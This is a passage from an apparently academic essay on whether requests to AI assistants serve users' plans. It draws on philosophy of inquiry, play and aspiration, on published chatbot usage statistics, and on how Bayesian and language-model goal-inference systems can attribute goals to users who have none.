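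The defender's best support comes from Daniel Friedman's *Intentions and Inquiry* (2024), which argues that to inquire is to act on an intention to answer a question. This intention involves a plan in Bratman's sense, which rules out incompatible plans and commits the inquirer to further steps. On this view, a particle physicist on her lunch break is still inquiring into the mass of a lepton. A scientist who has lost all curiosity about her assigned question is also inquiring, as long as she runs her experiments in order to answer it. Someone who merely daydreams about subatomic particles, and knows she has no plans to learn about them, is not an inquirer in the sense that concerns him.

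Daniel Friedman's account even covers a man passing the time. Seamus loves wolves and knows the word for "wolf" in over twenty languages. While waiting in line at a bookstore, he notices an Italian dictionary and checks that the word is "lupo", as he thought. Friedman suggests that Seamus has formed a new intention, which only something like certainty will satisfy.

But Seamus's plan ends when he finds the entry. Daniel Friedman himself argues that it is irrational to intend what you think you have already done, just as a sworn-in president can't sensibly intend to become president. So if Seamus had asked an assistant, the answer "Yes, it's *lupo*" would have completed his plan and left nothing more to help with. Friedman adds that settling on an answer commits a person to using it appropriately in later thought and action. But that is a readiness to rely on the answer if the occasion arises,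 and Seamus isn't checking the word in order to do anything with it.

The account matters more when one question serves another. Suppose the woman who wants to know why bees dance spends an evening asking what the dance looks like, how far a bee flies for food and whether it can find the sun behind clouds. She has no further use for the explanation, but each question is a step towards it. Her smaller requests are therefore planful, and an assistant that noticed what she was trying to understand could point out what she was missing. Her requests shouldn't be counted as unplanful, even though she asks them out of pure curiosity.

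The man with the atlas is different because he isn't spending his evening trying to answer a question. Jane Friedman discusses only inquiries with a focal question and says she isn't committed to all inquiry being like that. Dover (2023), in *Two Kinds of Curiosity*, argues that the leading models, which treat curiosity as a desire satisfied by knowing the answer to a question, miss one form of it. She calls this form "erotic curiosity", after the account of love in Plato's *Symposium*, and holds that its target is an object that matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually. *Love's Curiosity* describes it as a desire for "an indefinitely prolonged inquisitive activity" rather than for stable knowledge. That description may be a little grand for a man reading an atlas, but it fits the way people who love maps usually read them, without aiming to finish.

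If he has no overall question, something else must lead him from one topic to the next. One possible explanation, from Carruthers's *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, is that curiosity directly motivates investigative behaviour, whether innate or learned. Carruthers wants the theory to fit animals too. If he is right, each answer could make the man curious about a related topic, and that curiosity could move him to ask about it. The evening's topics would then be connected without a plan, and his description of the evening beforehand would be partly a prediction.

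That leaves the policy of following up whatever interests one. Daniel Friedman objects to the view that mere wondering counts as inquiry. People wonder about countless things in a single daydream, and if each one required them to pursue the answer, they would be constantly irrational. The policy faces the same difficulty. If it is strict, Jane Friedman violates it when she walks on past the boats, though she does nothing wrong. If it only tells her to follow things up when she feels like it, she never violates it, but it doesn't settle what to do.

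### Activities that can't be finished

The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *Midlife* (2017), calls activities with no end point *atelic*. Walking home is telic, since it aims at getting home and is over when you do. Going for a walk is atelic, because you can stop but never complete it. The difference shows in English, where people figure something out *in* an hour but browse *for* an hour. Daniel Friedman points out that phrases such as "answer the question" have a built-in stopping point, though he notes that Jane Friedman, in *The aim of inquiry?* (2024), finds much of the vocabulary of inquiry atelic.

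This matters because plan-based help usually brings someone closer to completing something. Allen and Perrault's railway program, for example, looked for obstacles between a traveller and her goal. But if an activity can't be completed, asking more questions doesn't bring anyone closer to completing it, so an assistant can't sensibly ask what remains to be done.

Atelic activities can still involve plans. Being a parent is atelic, and it generates many plans. Someone who walks in the hills for the sake of walking needs boots, a map and a way home. An assistant can help people start an atelic activity, keep it up or do it well, even though it can't help them finish. The man's plan is thin because exploring an atlas requires so little, not because exploring is atelic.

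An activity without an end point can also have some direction. *Wandering Inquiry* (Siegel, 2025) contrasts the usual picture of inquiry as guided and telic with mind-wandering, which is neither, according to the most developed philosophical theory of it. The evening with the atlas seems guided but not telic. After a good answer about Lake Baikal, the man asks about its seals and not about tax law. A defender could fairly say this gives an assistant something to follow. But the assistant would be following his interest, which changes with every answer, whereas a plan is useful partly because it stays the same while other things change.

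### Play

Games look more promising for the planning theorist. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner, for example, aims to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there. Players adopt a goal, and rules that forbid efficient ways of reaching it, for the sake of the activity that the goal and rules make possible.

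A player clearly has a plan during the game. A chess player, for example, is trying to checkmate her opponent. At every move she has to work out how to do that, and her plan rules out moves that lose her queen for nothing. If she asks an assistant whether she may castle while in check, her request belongs to that plan.

Nguyen calls the ends that players adopt in this way "disposable". In his example, friends open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They didn't care about green tokens before, but they may work hard to collect them during the game, and afterwards they scoop them into a plastic bag. Camp, commenting on Nguyen, thinks it isn't especially unusual for a disposable end to serve a further goal, since people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. The more distinctive case is what Nguyen calls *striving play*,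 in which a person takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

He gives the example of playing racquetball with his wife, which he took up for health and enjoyment. He has to try wholeheartedly to win, or the games are no fun. But if a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse, because he and his wife are evenly matched and the lessons would spoil that.

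An assistant that looks for plans is liable to make the same offer as the professional. It would correctly infer that he is trying to win, then conclude that he wants to get better at winning. Similarly, a user who asks for a hint with a crossword doesn't want the completed grid, although that is the quickest way to fill in the squares. In both cases the assistant can identify the player's thick plan and still go wrong, because the player cares about the goal only while the game lasts and doesn't want to reach it by just any means.

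The assistant might do better to serve the player's reason for playing, which is enjoyment. But Nguyen thinks that players have to put this reason out of mind while they play. A friend's ten-year-old son enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that, whenever his father was about to lose, the boy offered him free cash so that he could bankrupt him again. The boy was pursuing enjoyment directly, and the result was no longer quite a game. MacIver (2025), in *Asking for purpose disrupts action*, suspects that the point applies well beyond games, because people who try to keep in mind everything an activity is for will mostly fail to act fluently. But he admits an exception. When he plays the board game *Root* with a friend, they sometimes remark that a move is probably bad but would be funny, and make it anyway. A defender of thin plans can cite this as a case where wanting to have fun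 affects a particular choice.

Some play has no goal, even temporarily. Nguyen accepts that Suits's definition leaves out make-believe, which may involve no obstacles. A user who asks an assistant to talk like a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark isn't trying to win anything. Russell (2022), in *Idleness as Play and Leisure*, extends the idea of play to pottering in the garden and getting up slowly in the morning. He is responding to the philosopher Brian O'Connor, who characterizes idleness by the absence of guiding purposes and disciplined goal-directed activity. But Russell's examples of idleness also include relaxing at a friend's cottage, which someone has to arrange. So a user's requests may still belong to a plan when she is at leisure.

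### Exploration before a decision

A woman who is tired of her job asks an assistant what flats cost in Porto, then what the winters are like, then whether Portuguese is hard to learn. She hasn't decided to move, but she may have resolved to decide whether she will. If her lease runs out in June and she has resolved to choose by May, she has a thick plan. It requires her to work out what she needs to know, and it rules out signing a new lease in April. But plenty of people ask questions like these for years without resolving to decide anything.

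The philosopher Agnes Callard describes an intermediate case in *Aspiration* (2018). An aspirant is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully hold, like someone who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love music that she doesn't much enjoy now. She can't say exactly what she is working towards, because she would have to love the music already to see fully what is good about it. Callard thinks she is still acting rationally and not just drifting. She has plans, since she has to enrol and turn up, and if she asks an assistant for a recording to begin with, her request serves them. But her plan filters options poorly, because she can't yet tell which recordings would help. Aspiration therefore supports the defender more than the objector, as long as the defender accepts plans whose ends are still unclear to the people who have them. The woman asking about Porto isn't yet an aspirant,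 because she isn't trying to become someone who loves living there.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges Bratman more radically. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions by comparing their outcomes with what it expected. In the *model-based* version, the agent also learns how likely an action is to lead from one state to another, so it can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them. The abstract equates planning with this kind of simulation. Some of the evidence comes from tasks in which a person's first choice affects which options they are likely to get next. People's first choices reflect those probabilities as well as their past rewards, as one would expect if they were simulating what came next.

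According to the abstract, Bratman thinks that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation and shifts a person from reasoning about goals to reasoning about means. But if planning is simulation, people judge how good a goal is by simulating the means, and so choose the two together. This fits the woman asking about Porto rather well. She looks into rents before deciding to move, because they will help determine whether she wants to.

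As an objection to Bratman, this seems overstated. Someone who simulates possible futures still has to stop and commit herself, and Bratman's theory allows her to think about means before she does. The people in the two-stage tasks also had an end from the beginning, since they were choosing for rewards. Still, aims can form during action, because an agent that learns values from outcomes can begin by trying things and only later have a definite aim.

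Even if the woman eventually moves to Porto, she had no *plan* to move when she asked her questions, because she hadn't settled on anything. She was *planning* in the abstract's sense, since she was simulating a life there. An assistant that answered her third question with a timetable for the move would have assumed a decision she hadn't yet made.

### The dilemma

Each of these activities can go with a thick plan or a thin one, and Bratman's three tests separate them.

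| Supposed plan | What does it settle? | What problems about means does it pose? | What does it filter out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why bees dance | Which question to pursue | Which smaller questions to answer first | Facts about bees that don't bear on dancing |
| Explore the atlas this evening | How to spend the evening | Hardly any | Going out, but almost no topic |
| Win this game of chess | What to aim at until the game ends | What to do at every move | Losing moves |
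| Have fun for an hour | How to spend the hour | Few | Whatever is dull |
| Decide by May whether to move to Porto | That she will decide, and when | What to find out first | A new lease in April |
| See whether Porto appeals | Almost nothing | Few definite ones | Almost nothing |

Defenders of the view that requests belong to plans face a dilemma. A specific plan, such as finding out why bees dance, would help an assistant choose its replies, but many people who ask a string of questions don't have one. They do have a loose plan, such as exploring the atlas, but an assistant that discovers it learns very little about what to say.

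A defender might look for a plan of intermediate thickness, since thickness is a matter of degree, but a more specific plan is riskier to attribute. Everyone learning about bees in order to keep them is learning about bees, but some people learn about bees for other reasons. So a user can't be more likely to have the specific plan than the general one, and she will usually be less likely to. The specific plan would be more useful to know because it rules more out, but that also gives the assistant more ways to be wrong.

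An assistant can still sometimes be right to attribute a specific plan. If the user has just asked what a hive and a smoker cost, it may be nearly certain that she means to keep bees. But the evidence for this is her questions about equipment, and the general doctrine that requests belong to plans adds nothing to it.

### What a thin plan can still guide

The defender can also reply that, even if thin plans rule out almost nothing in the *content* of an answer, an assistant also has to choose a tone and a length, and to know when to stop. A plan to amuse oneself for an hour seems relevant to all of these. The man with the atlas would probably enjoy a comparison with Roman legions more than a careful discussion of how to estimate walking speeds. Someone who plays chess against an assistant for fun would probably like an opponent she can sometimes beat. Nguyen would refuse the racquetball lessons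 for the same reason.

The reply is right about tone, and calling thin plans useless would be an exaggeration. It is less convincing about length. Some people read encyclopedias for pleasure, and the man might be delighted by eight paragraphs on the Diomede Islands, so an assistant that knows he wants amusement can't infer that he wants a short answer.

The reply is weakest on when to stop. A plan to have fun for an hour includes a time limit, but so does a plan to do one's accounts for an hour, and nothing in the fun itself determines when the man has had enough. Jane Friedman observes that boredom or interruption can end an active inquiry before the inquirer settles the question. If this happens to the woman investigating bees, she leaves something undone, and an assistant might reasonably offer to continue tomorrow. The man with the atlas leaves nothing unfinished when he gets bored and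 goes to bed.

The part of the defender's reply that succeeds also concedes a point to the objector. An assistant that gets the tone right for the man leaves out the border crossings because he has no use for them. To do that, it has to recognize that he wants nothing further from the answer, which is what the objector wanted it to recognize. The defender can still call his evening a plan, but both sides then agree that the assistant should answer his question in a way he will enjoy and not look for the next step.

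## How much use of AI assistants serves no plan?

Premise 2 is about *many* requests, and the man with the atlas may be unusual. The companies that run assistants publish a good deal about how people use them, so the natural way to estimate the share of requests that serve no plan is to look at their figures.

### What the ChatGPT figures count

The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke published in September 2025. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the study covered more than a million conversations from consumer accounts, excluding business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone not logged in. No human read the messages. Language models classified 49% as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing. The share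 of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in a year.

None of these numbers can be taken as the share of use that serves no plan, because of how the categories are defined. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) reused the study's classifiers in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* and printed the instructions in an appendix. Asking covers requests for facts or advice that should leave the user "better informed" or help them "make better decisions". Doing covers requests for ChatGPT to perform a task, usually one with an output that the model mostly creates. Expressing covers everything else.

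The second half of the definition of Asking implies a purpose, since someone who wants to make a better decision has a decision to make. The first half implies almost none, because any good answer leaves a person better informed. The category therefore mixes requests that belong to plans with requests that don't, and the objection depends on telling them apart. The examples in the instructions include "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about what to look for in a health plan during open enrollment, the period when Americans can change their insurance. The insurance question almost certainly belongs to a plan, and one with a deadline. The Lincoln question could come from a student with an essay to finish or from someone who has just watched a film about him.

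OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of regularly updated usage statistics, now defines Asking more briefly, as seeking information or clarification. This is an improvement, but only the description seems to have changed. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the statistics still rely on the classifier instructions from the 2025 paper.

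The other labels don't separate use that serves a plan from use that doesn't, either. Requests for a cover letter and for a limerick about the neighbour's cat both count as Doing. "Thanks, that fixed it" counts as Expressing because it asks for nothing, even though the whole conversation it ends served a plan.

"Non-work" may be the most misleading label. The instructions are to judge whether a message is likely to be part of someone's work, and they give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of one that isn't. A person who asks that presumably has a pimple and means to treat it. The category also covers most of what people plan outside their jobs, such as dinners, weddings and house moves.

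The timing of personal requests also suggests that many serve plans. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. People who read recipes for pleasure would have little reason to do it mainly at dinnertime.

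### Newer figures for the same categories

OpenAI now classifies a million consumer messages a month. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that the non-work share in this series rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. OpenAI revised the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, so the series isn't directly comparable with the 2025 paper, and its lower non-work share doesn't show that personal use has declined. The largest topic Rijo reports is practical guidance, at 28.1% of requests. This includes tutoring, exercise routines and ideas for creative projects, much of which must serve plans.

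OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes use outside work as "more exploratory" because Asking is the largest category there. The description adds no evidence about why people ask, so it doesn't add support for the objection.

Ma and colleagues studied 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that researchers built by offering free chatbot access in exchange for transcripts. They compared these conversations with an earlier release of OpenAI's statistics. The results show how much the mix of uses depends on whose messages are in the sample.

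| Sample | Asking | Doing | Expressing | Non-work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study of 2025 | 49% | 40% | 11% | over 70% |
| OpenAI's statistics before the October 2026 revision | 42.1% | 39.8% | 18.1% | 62.7% |
| Australian WildChat conversations | 13.9% | 74.8% | 11.3% | 38.9% |

The figures for play and casual talk vary even more. In the 2025 study, games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection another 1.9%. Ma and colleagues group these topics with greetings and chitchat as "self-expression". Self-expression made up 16.7% of their Australian conversations over the whole period, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's statistics. Its share of the Australian conversations was below 10% for most of 2023 and 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. A change that large within one dataset may be due as much to who was using the free service as to any general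 change in habits.

Even talk of this kind can serve a plan. *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of how people's relationships with the chatbot develop, found that role-play made up 43.3% of the conversations in which participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, and mental health 24.3%. Someone who talks to it about their distress may only want to be heard, or may be trying to decide whether to leave a marriage.

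Other taxonomies have the same gap. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service for comparing language models, reports an analysis of over 175,000 conversations that found four dominant types: learning, advice seeking, content generation and information retrieval. "Learning" covers both studying for an exam and learning something for its own sake. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) built their *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* from 1,193 conversations. They classified what users observably ask for, because the same action can have "vastly different motivations". They also consider models of purely goal-directed behaviour insufficient to explain how people use conversational AI. Their caution is sensible, but a taxonomy of observable actions can't show whether a request belongs to a plan.

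### The nearest thing to an unplanful category

Of these studies, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) comes closest to the right category. It sampled up to 250 users per country of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024, for a total of 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations. Its categories come from labour economists' research on how people divide their time, so they include leisure, which covers entertainment, hobbies, socializing, play and "informal self-learning with no clear external stakes or deadlines".

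In this sample, 67.6% of users had at least one leisure conversation. Of those, 31.4% had mostly leisure conversations, or about a fifth of all users in the sample. These figures don't describe overall use, since a small country could contribute as many users as a large one. But they suggest that leisure use is common among chatbot users.

Leisure can still involve a plan. A woman building a kayak in her garage has a more detailed plan than many people have at work. The classifier may also miss idle questions. Its instructions tell it to "try to infer the goal that they are pursuing" when a user is learning, and to assign formally worded, homework-like questions to schooling. An idle question such as "How long would it take to walk from Lisbon to Vladivostok?" could be counted as schooling because it resembles an arithmetic exercise. These instructions are reasonable for a study of how people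 spend their time, but they push the count towards goals, the same tendency that the objection attributes to assistants.

Daepp and Slaughter also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, to exclude one-off tests. People who try a chatbot once to see what it does are among the most likely to have no plan. Even humans find the labels hard to apply, since the two researchers agreed on only 69.8% of the conversations they used to check the classifier.

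*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots for advice, comes closer to the right distinction. Its classifier separates requests for help with a real personal decision from factual and how-to questions "with no personal stake". But people often leave their stake out of the request. A man who asks how to change a tap washer may have a flooded kitchen and not mention it.

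In offices, the share of use that serves no plan looks small. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, during one week in February 2026. A little over 2% were informal exchange or entertainment, and the paper estimates that about 10% of use is personal. This setting is much like the railway booth, where a hearer could nearly always assume a plan, so the figures can't be carried over to an assistant that people also use outside work.

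### Have agents changed the mix?

Assistants now also work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing and testing a program. According to Anthropic's June report, Claude sessions increasingly consist of such tasks. This may reduce the share of use that serves no plan, because few people delegate a day's programming for no reason.

In the Claude.ai chat window, however, the personal share of conversations rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, according to the trade publication PPC Land's account of the March edition of the Economic Index. More casual users had signed up, some after a Super Bowl advertisement, and students in several countries were on holiday. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) adds that coding was moving out of Claude.ai and into more automated workflows. When coding leaves the chat window, the remaining conversations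 look more personal even if nobody's habits have changed. OpenAI's consumer statistics have a similar bias, since they exclude its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that such exclusions understate use at work and in education.

By June, personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This difference is larger than the change in the mix between the two reports that PPC Land compares.

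Agents also make it harder to decide what total a share should be measured against. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while the median session in its coding agent, Claude Code, takes a single prompt. If we count messages, the same planned job counts 13 times as much in chat. Delegating work to agents could therefore raise the share of messages that serve no plan while lowering the share of assistants' total work that serves no plan.

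A long task need not serve a plan of the user's either. Gaming is among the subjects that gain most in Claude Code at weekends. If someone tells an agent on a Saturday to build a game about a pigeon that runs a bank, the agent takes many steps to build it, but the user may have no more use for the game than the man with the map has for his answer.

### What people say when researchers ask them

All these studies infer purposes from what users type. Researchers have sometimes asked users of older tools about their purposes directly, but the results are evidence about those tools, not AI assistants.

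In 2017, Philipp Singer and colleagues published a survey of English Wikipedia readers, with almost 30,000 responses. A short questionnaire asked people why they were reading the article they were on. The possible answers included work or school, a personal decision, wanting to learn about a topic that mattered to them, and being bored or exploring at random. The researchers linked the answers to the readers' browsing and found that bored and randomly exploring readers moved quickly through long series of articles on different topics, while those reading for work or school spent longer on each page. A later survey of 14 language editions found that the mix of motives varied considerably between them.

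This design suits the question much better, because boredom and a personal decision are separate answers. But some other answers, such as having heard about the topic in a conversation or in the media, describe what prompted the reading and not its purpose. For example, someone who heard about a drug on the radio might read about it out of curiosity or because they take it.

In 2004, Daniel Rose and Danny Levinson sorted web search queries by the goal behind them. They called a query "undirected" if the user wanted to learn anything and everything about a topic. This category describes how broad a request is, not whether it serves a plan. A novelist whose hero is colour-blind might search for "color blindness" with no narrower question in mind, and her search would still serve her book. The man with the map asked a specific question, so it wouldn't count as undirected.

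Max Wilson and David Elsweiler came closer with their work on what they call casual-leisure search. They used Twitter posts and diaries about television to describe people who search to pass the time or amuse themselves, and who care more about the experience of searching than about finding anything. Their work shows that such searches exist and that models of search as problem-solving fit them badly, but it wasn't designed to measure how common they are.

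*Living with AI Companions* (2026) provides some evidence of people's reasons for using chatbots. It used a language model to code survey responses about how people view or use chatbots, marking separately whether each response showed signs of productivity, entertainment, social use or curiosity. This sensibly allows a response to fit several categories. But the survey question concerns a person's use in general rather than a particular request, and "productivity" includes using a chatbot to obtain information, so it would include a good deal of idle curiosity.

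### Bounds, and a survey that could supply them

These data don't support a defensible lower or upper bound on the share of use that serves no plan. The 0.4% for games and role-play could be too high as a minimum, because some role-play serves a plan, such as rehearsing a job interview. The 67.8% for non-work use could be too low as a maximum, because people also ask idle questions about their work, like an accountant who wonders who invented double-entry bookkeeping. Even if both figures held, a range from under 1% to over two-thirds would be too wide to help a designer much.

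Premise 2 requires less than this because its wording is "many", not "most". By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University. If only one in a hundred served no plan, that would be 25 million a day. The true share is unlikely to be lower, given how many of Daepp and Slaughter's users had leisure conversations. So the premise is very probably true as a claim about numbers, but the data show very little about how often an assistant would be wrong to assume a plan.

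A survey could answer much of this question. Anthropic has already linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions without exposing individual conversations, but it asked about their work and their expectations of AI. A company could instead pick messages at random and ask the sender, before the reply appears, "What is this for?" The possible answers would be something the sender has already decided to do, a decision they are trying to make, a larger question they are trying to answer, nothing beyond having the reply, and "I don't know".

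People who are asked for a purpose may invent one, so "nothing beyond having the reply" should be as easy to choose as the other answers, and half of the respondents should see it first. A thin plan, such as relaxing for an hour, should count under that answer. Respondents who mention a decision should also say whether they had resolved to make it, since the woman who asks about flats in Porto may not have.

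Following up a week later to ask whether the person had used the answer would help, but it couldn't replace the first question, because acting on an answer later doesn't show that the person had a plan when they asked. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that what people asked a travel company's assistant about was correlated with the kinds of products they went on to buy, and concluded that the questions were "not idle browsing". This is plausible on a travel site, but someone can ask about Lisbon idly on Monday, like the sound of it, and book a flight on Thursday.

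The people who answer would also differ from those who don't. A user in the middle of an urgent job will probably dismiss the question, while a bored one may welcome it, which would inflate the share of use that seems to serve no plan. Singer and colleagues faced the same problem and reweighted their responses using log data on other readers. The survey should cover agents as well as chat, and report its results by message and by user.

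The lower bound would then count only the people who chose "nothing beyond having the reply", and the upper bound would add those who said they didn't know. With 10,000 answers and a true share of around 10%, the sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, so most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the people who never answered.

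## Why would a system that looks for goals find them where there are none?

Suppose a survey showed that for half of all messages, the user wants nothing beyond the reply. That would confirm premise 2 but not premise 3, which holds that an assistant following the planning picture will credit these users with goals they don't have. The assistant might still notice when a user has no plan, depending on how it infers goals.

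Allen and Perrault's railway program inferred goals using hand-written rules. A common approach today uses probability instead, and the argument for premise 3 is easiest to see with this approach.

### Bayes' rule and the walk from Lisbon

The system starts with a list of candidate goals. It gives each one a *prior*, which is the probability that a user has that goal before the system has read the message. It then estimates a *likelihood*, which is how probable it is that someone with that goal would send this message. Finally, it combines the two with Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the message:

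P(g | m) = P(m | g) × P(g) ÷ Σ P(m | h) × P(h)

Here m is the message, g is the candidate in question, and the sum runs over every candidate h on the list. Dividing by the sum makes the posteriors add up to one.

A user who asks "How long would it take to walk from Lisbon to Vladivostok?" may be preparing a walk, writing fiction, or pursuing no further goal. The priors and likelihoods below for these three hypotheses are invented for illustration. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so dividing them all by a thousand would give the same posteriors.

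| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior without the third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a walk | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Writing fiction | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| No further goal | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.000475 | 0.54 | – |

With all three candidates, the system rates it most likely that the user just wants to know. If the designer leaves that candidate out, the system assigns all the probability to the user being a walker or a novelist, although the message is the same.

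A system will find a goal behind every request if its list of hypotheses contains only goals. The probabilities on the list have to add up to one, so the system assigns probability one to the user having one of those goals before any message arrives, and no message can change that. The problem comes from the designer's choice of hypotheses rather than from Bayes' rule. For the system to infer whether the user has a goal at all, the designer needs to include a *no-plan hypothesis*, which explicitly states that the request serves no further goal.

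More evidence doesn't help a system that leaves out "no further goal" as a candidate. Suppose the man with the map next asks whether anyone lives on the Diomede Islands. The question is odd for the walker or the novelist, so let its likelihood be 0.0001 for each of them and 0.0005 for someone with no further goal. With all three candidates, the probability of no further goal rises from 0.54 to 0.86. With only the walker and the novelist, each stays at 0.5, because the question fits both goals equally badly and the rule only compares candidates with each other.

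### How much depends on the prior

In the example, the message is evidence for a goal, because the walker is forty times as likely to send it as someone with no further goal, and the novelist is ten times as likely. Most specific questions will also be evidence for a goal. People who are merely curious ask about many things, such as wolves, railway tracks and the presidents after Lincoln, so they are unlikely to ask any particular question. Someone with a plan concentrates on a few questions and is much more likely to ask each of them.

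The no-plan hypothesis therefore becomes probable only if its prior is high. Suppose we keep the likelihoods and the four-to-one ratio of novelists to walkers, but change the prior for no further goal. At 0.99, the posterior is 0.86. At 0.8 it is only 0.2, and at 0.5 it is about 0.06. The prior has to be above roughly 0.94 for "no further goal" to be more probable than the two goals together. So if a designer adds the hypothesis but gives it a modest prior, the system will behave almost as if the hypothesis had been left out.

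The right prior for the hypothesis that a request has no plan behind it also varies with the setting. At a railway information booth it is close to zero, so Allen and Perrault lost little by leaving the hypothesis out. For a general assistant, the survey proposed above, which asks people what a message is for before they see the reply, would provide an estimate. Until someone runs it, designers have to guess the prior.

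A defender of the planning picture might replace "no further goal" on the list with a thin plan, such as "to pass the evening pleasantly". This would work equally well, as long as the system treats that plan as leaving nothing further to help with. Someone with the plan might ask almost anything, so any particular request would be about as unlikely under it as under "no further goal".

### An unknown goal and no goal

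Real systems can't list every possible goal in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called GOOD ("GOals from Open-ended Dialogue"). In the paper's running example, a shopper starts by asking for cake ingredients and gradually reveals that she wants a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve. A language model reads the conversation, proposes candidate sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

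One version of GOOD ranks them by asking a language model to compare two sets at a time. The winner gets two points for winning, and the loser gets two for losing. If the model finds both sets equally likely, each gets a win, and if it finds both equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The program then estimates each set's win rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, and acts on sets with a high rate and low uncertainty. Unlike posteriors, these win rates don't have to add up to one, so the argument that relies on that doesn't apply directly to GOOD. Every set could do badly, and the program would then have no goal it was confident enough to act on.

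GOOD also has a default candidate, "Baseline", which is there from the start and is chosen when no other set is likely. The instructions to the language model describe it as an "'other' goal list that is undefined", so it stands for a goal that the program hasn't generated yet rather than for the absence of a plan.

The difference matters even when the probabilities are the same. If we relabel the third row of the table "some other goal", it still gets 0.54. But an assistant can answer and stop if it infers that the user has no further goal, whereas inferring an unknown goal gives it a reason to keep looking. GOOD keeps looking by proposing new sets of goals, and it can continue the conversation to find out about the uncertain ones. If the shopper's cart already seems nearly complete, GOOD's instructions are to "go have more dialogue". Baseline can stop the program from settling too early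 on the wrong goal, but it doesn't allow for a user who has none. A complete list would include both "some other goal" and "no further goal".

Ma and colleagues also tested how much a ranking method depends on its list of candidates, using 30 multiple-choice questions in place of users. When the right answer was guaranteed to be on the list, the pairwise method chose it every time. When a model generated the candidates and the right answer might be missing, the method succeeded on only a third of the questions. Other ways of ranking the generated candidates did no better. But every question had a right answer, so even this test didn't include a case where the method should have rejected every candidate because no right answer existed.

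The theory behind GOOD is more flexible than the program. It extends *assistance games*, mathematical models in which a person knows what she wants and a machine has to infer it from what she does, by giving the person a set of goals that can grow and shrink. The machine removes each goal after satisfying it, and the definition allows the set to become empty. That would describe the man with the map quite well, since his one goal is to know the figure, and it disappears when he reads the reply.

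Workplace assistants raise the same problem over a longer period. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems keep a lasting graph of a worker's goals, so that they can connect each request to the wider outcomes it serves. Each goal would come with answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the broader ones above it, and "how" links it to the steps below it. This structure is much like Bratman's hierarchy of ends and means.

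They limit the proposal to knowledge work ("we do not examine goals outside work"), though they think it may also suit personal pursuits in areas such as education or health. They say systems should "selectively connect" a request to the goals it may serve, and shouldn't automatically treat an inferred goal the same as one the worker has endorsed. Exploratory work such as research may need goals that stay "deliberately provisional". They also note that goals are about what people want to happen next, but most of the evidence for inferring them is about what people have already done.

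These precautions would probably prevent many mistakes, but they don't give the system a no-plan hypothesis. "Selectively" mostly concerns which goals, and how much of the graph, a system should retrieve for a given request. Treating a goal as provisional still assumes that there is one. Molinaro and colleagues also suggest that a missing answer to one of the seven questions could show that a goal needs further specification. If the graph recorded the question about Lisbon, the blank entry under "why" would look like something for the system to fill in. The designers could fix this by allowing "nothing further" as an answer, distinct from a blank.

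Storing goals could make an early mistake worse, because a stored goal makes the system more likely to read later requests as serving it. Once the graph contains a provisional goal of walking across Eurasia, a question about Siberian rainfall looks like confirmation, even if the man asks it for the same reason he asked the first one. The proposal includes no measurements, so we don't know how often this would happen.

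### Systems that have to find something

A system can also find goals that aren't there because it is instructed to produce results. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that infers people's motives from several days of screen activity. A language model first turns screenshots into observations about what the user did. It then groups each day's observations into "insights" about why, and repeats the process across days. For instance, someone who switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour on keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline may enjoy setting up productivity systems more than using them.

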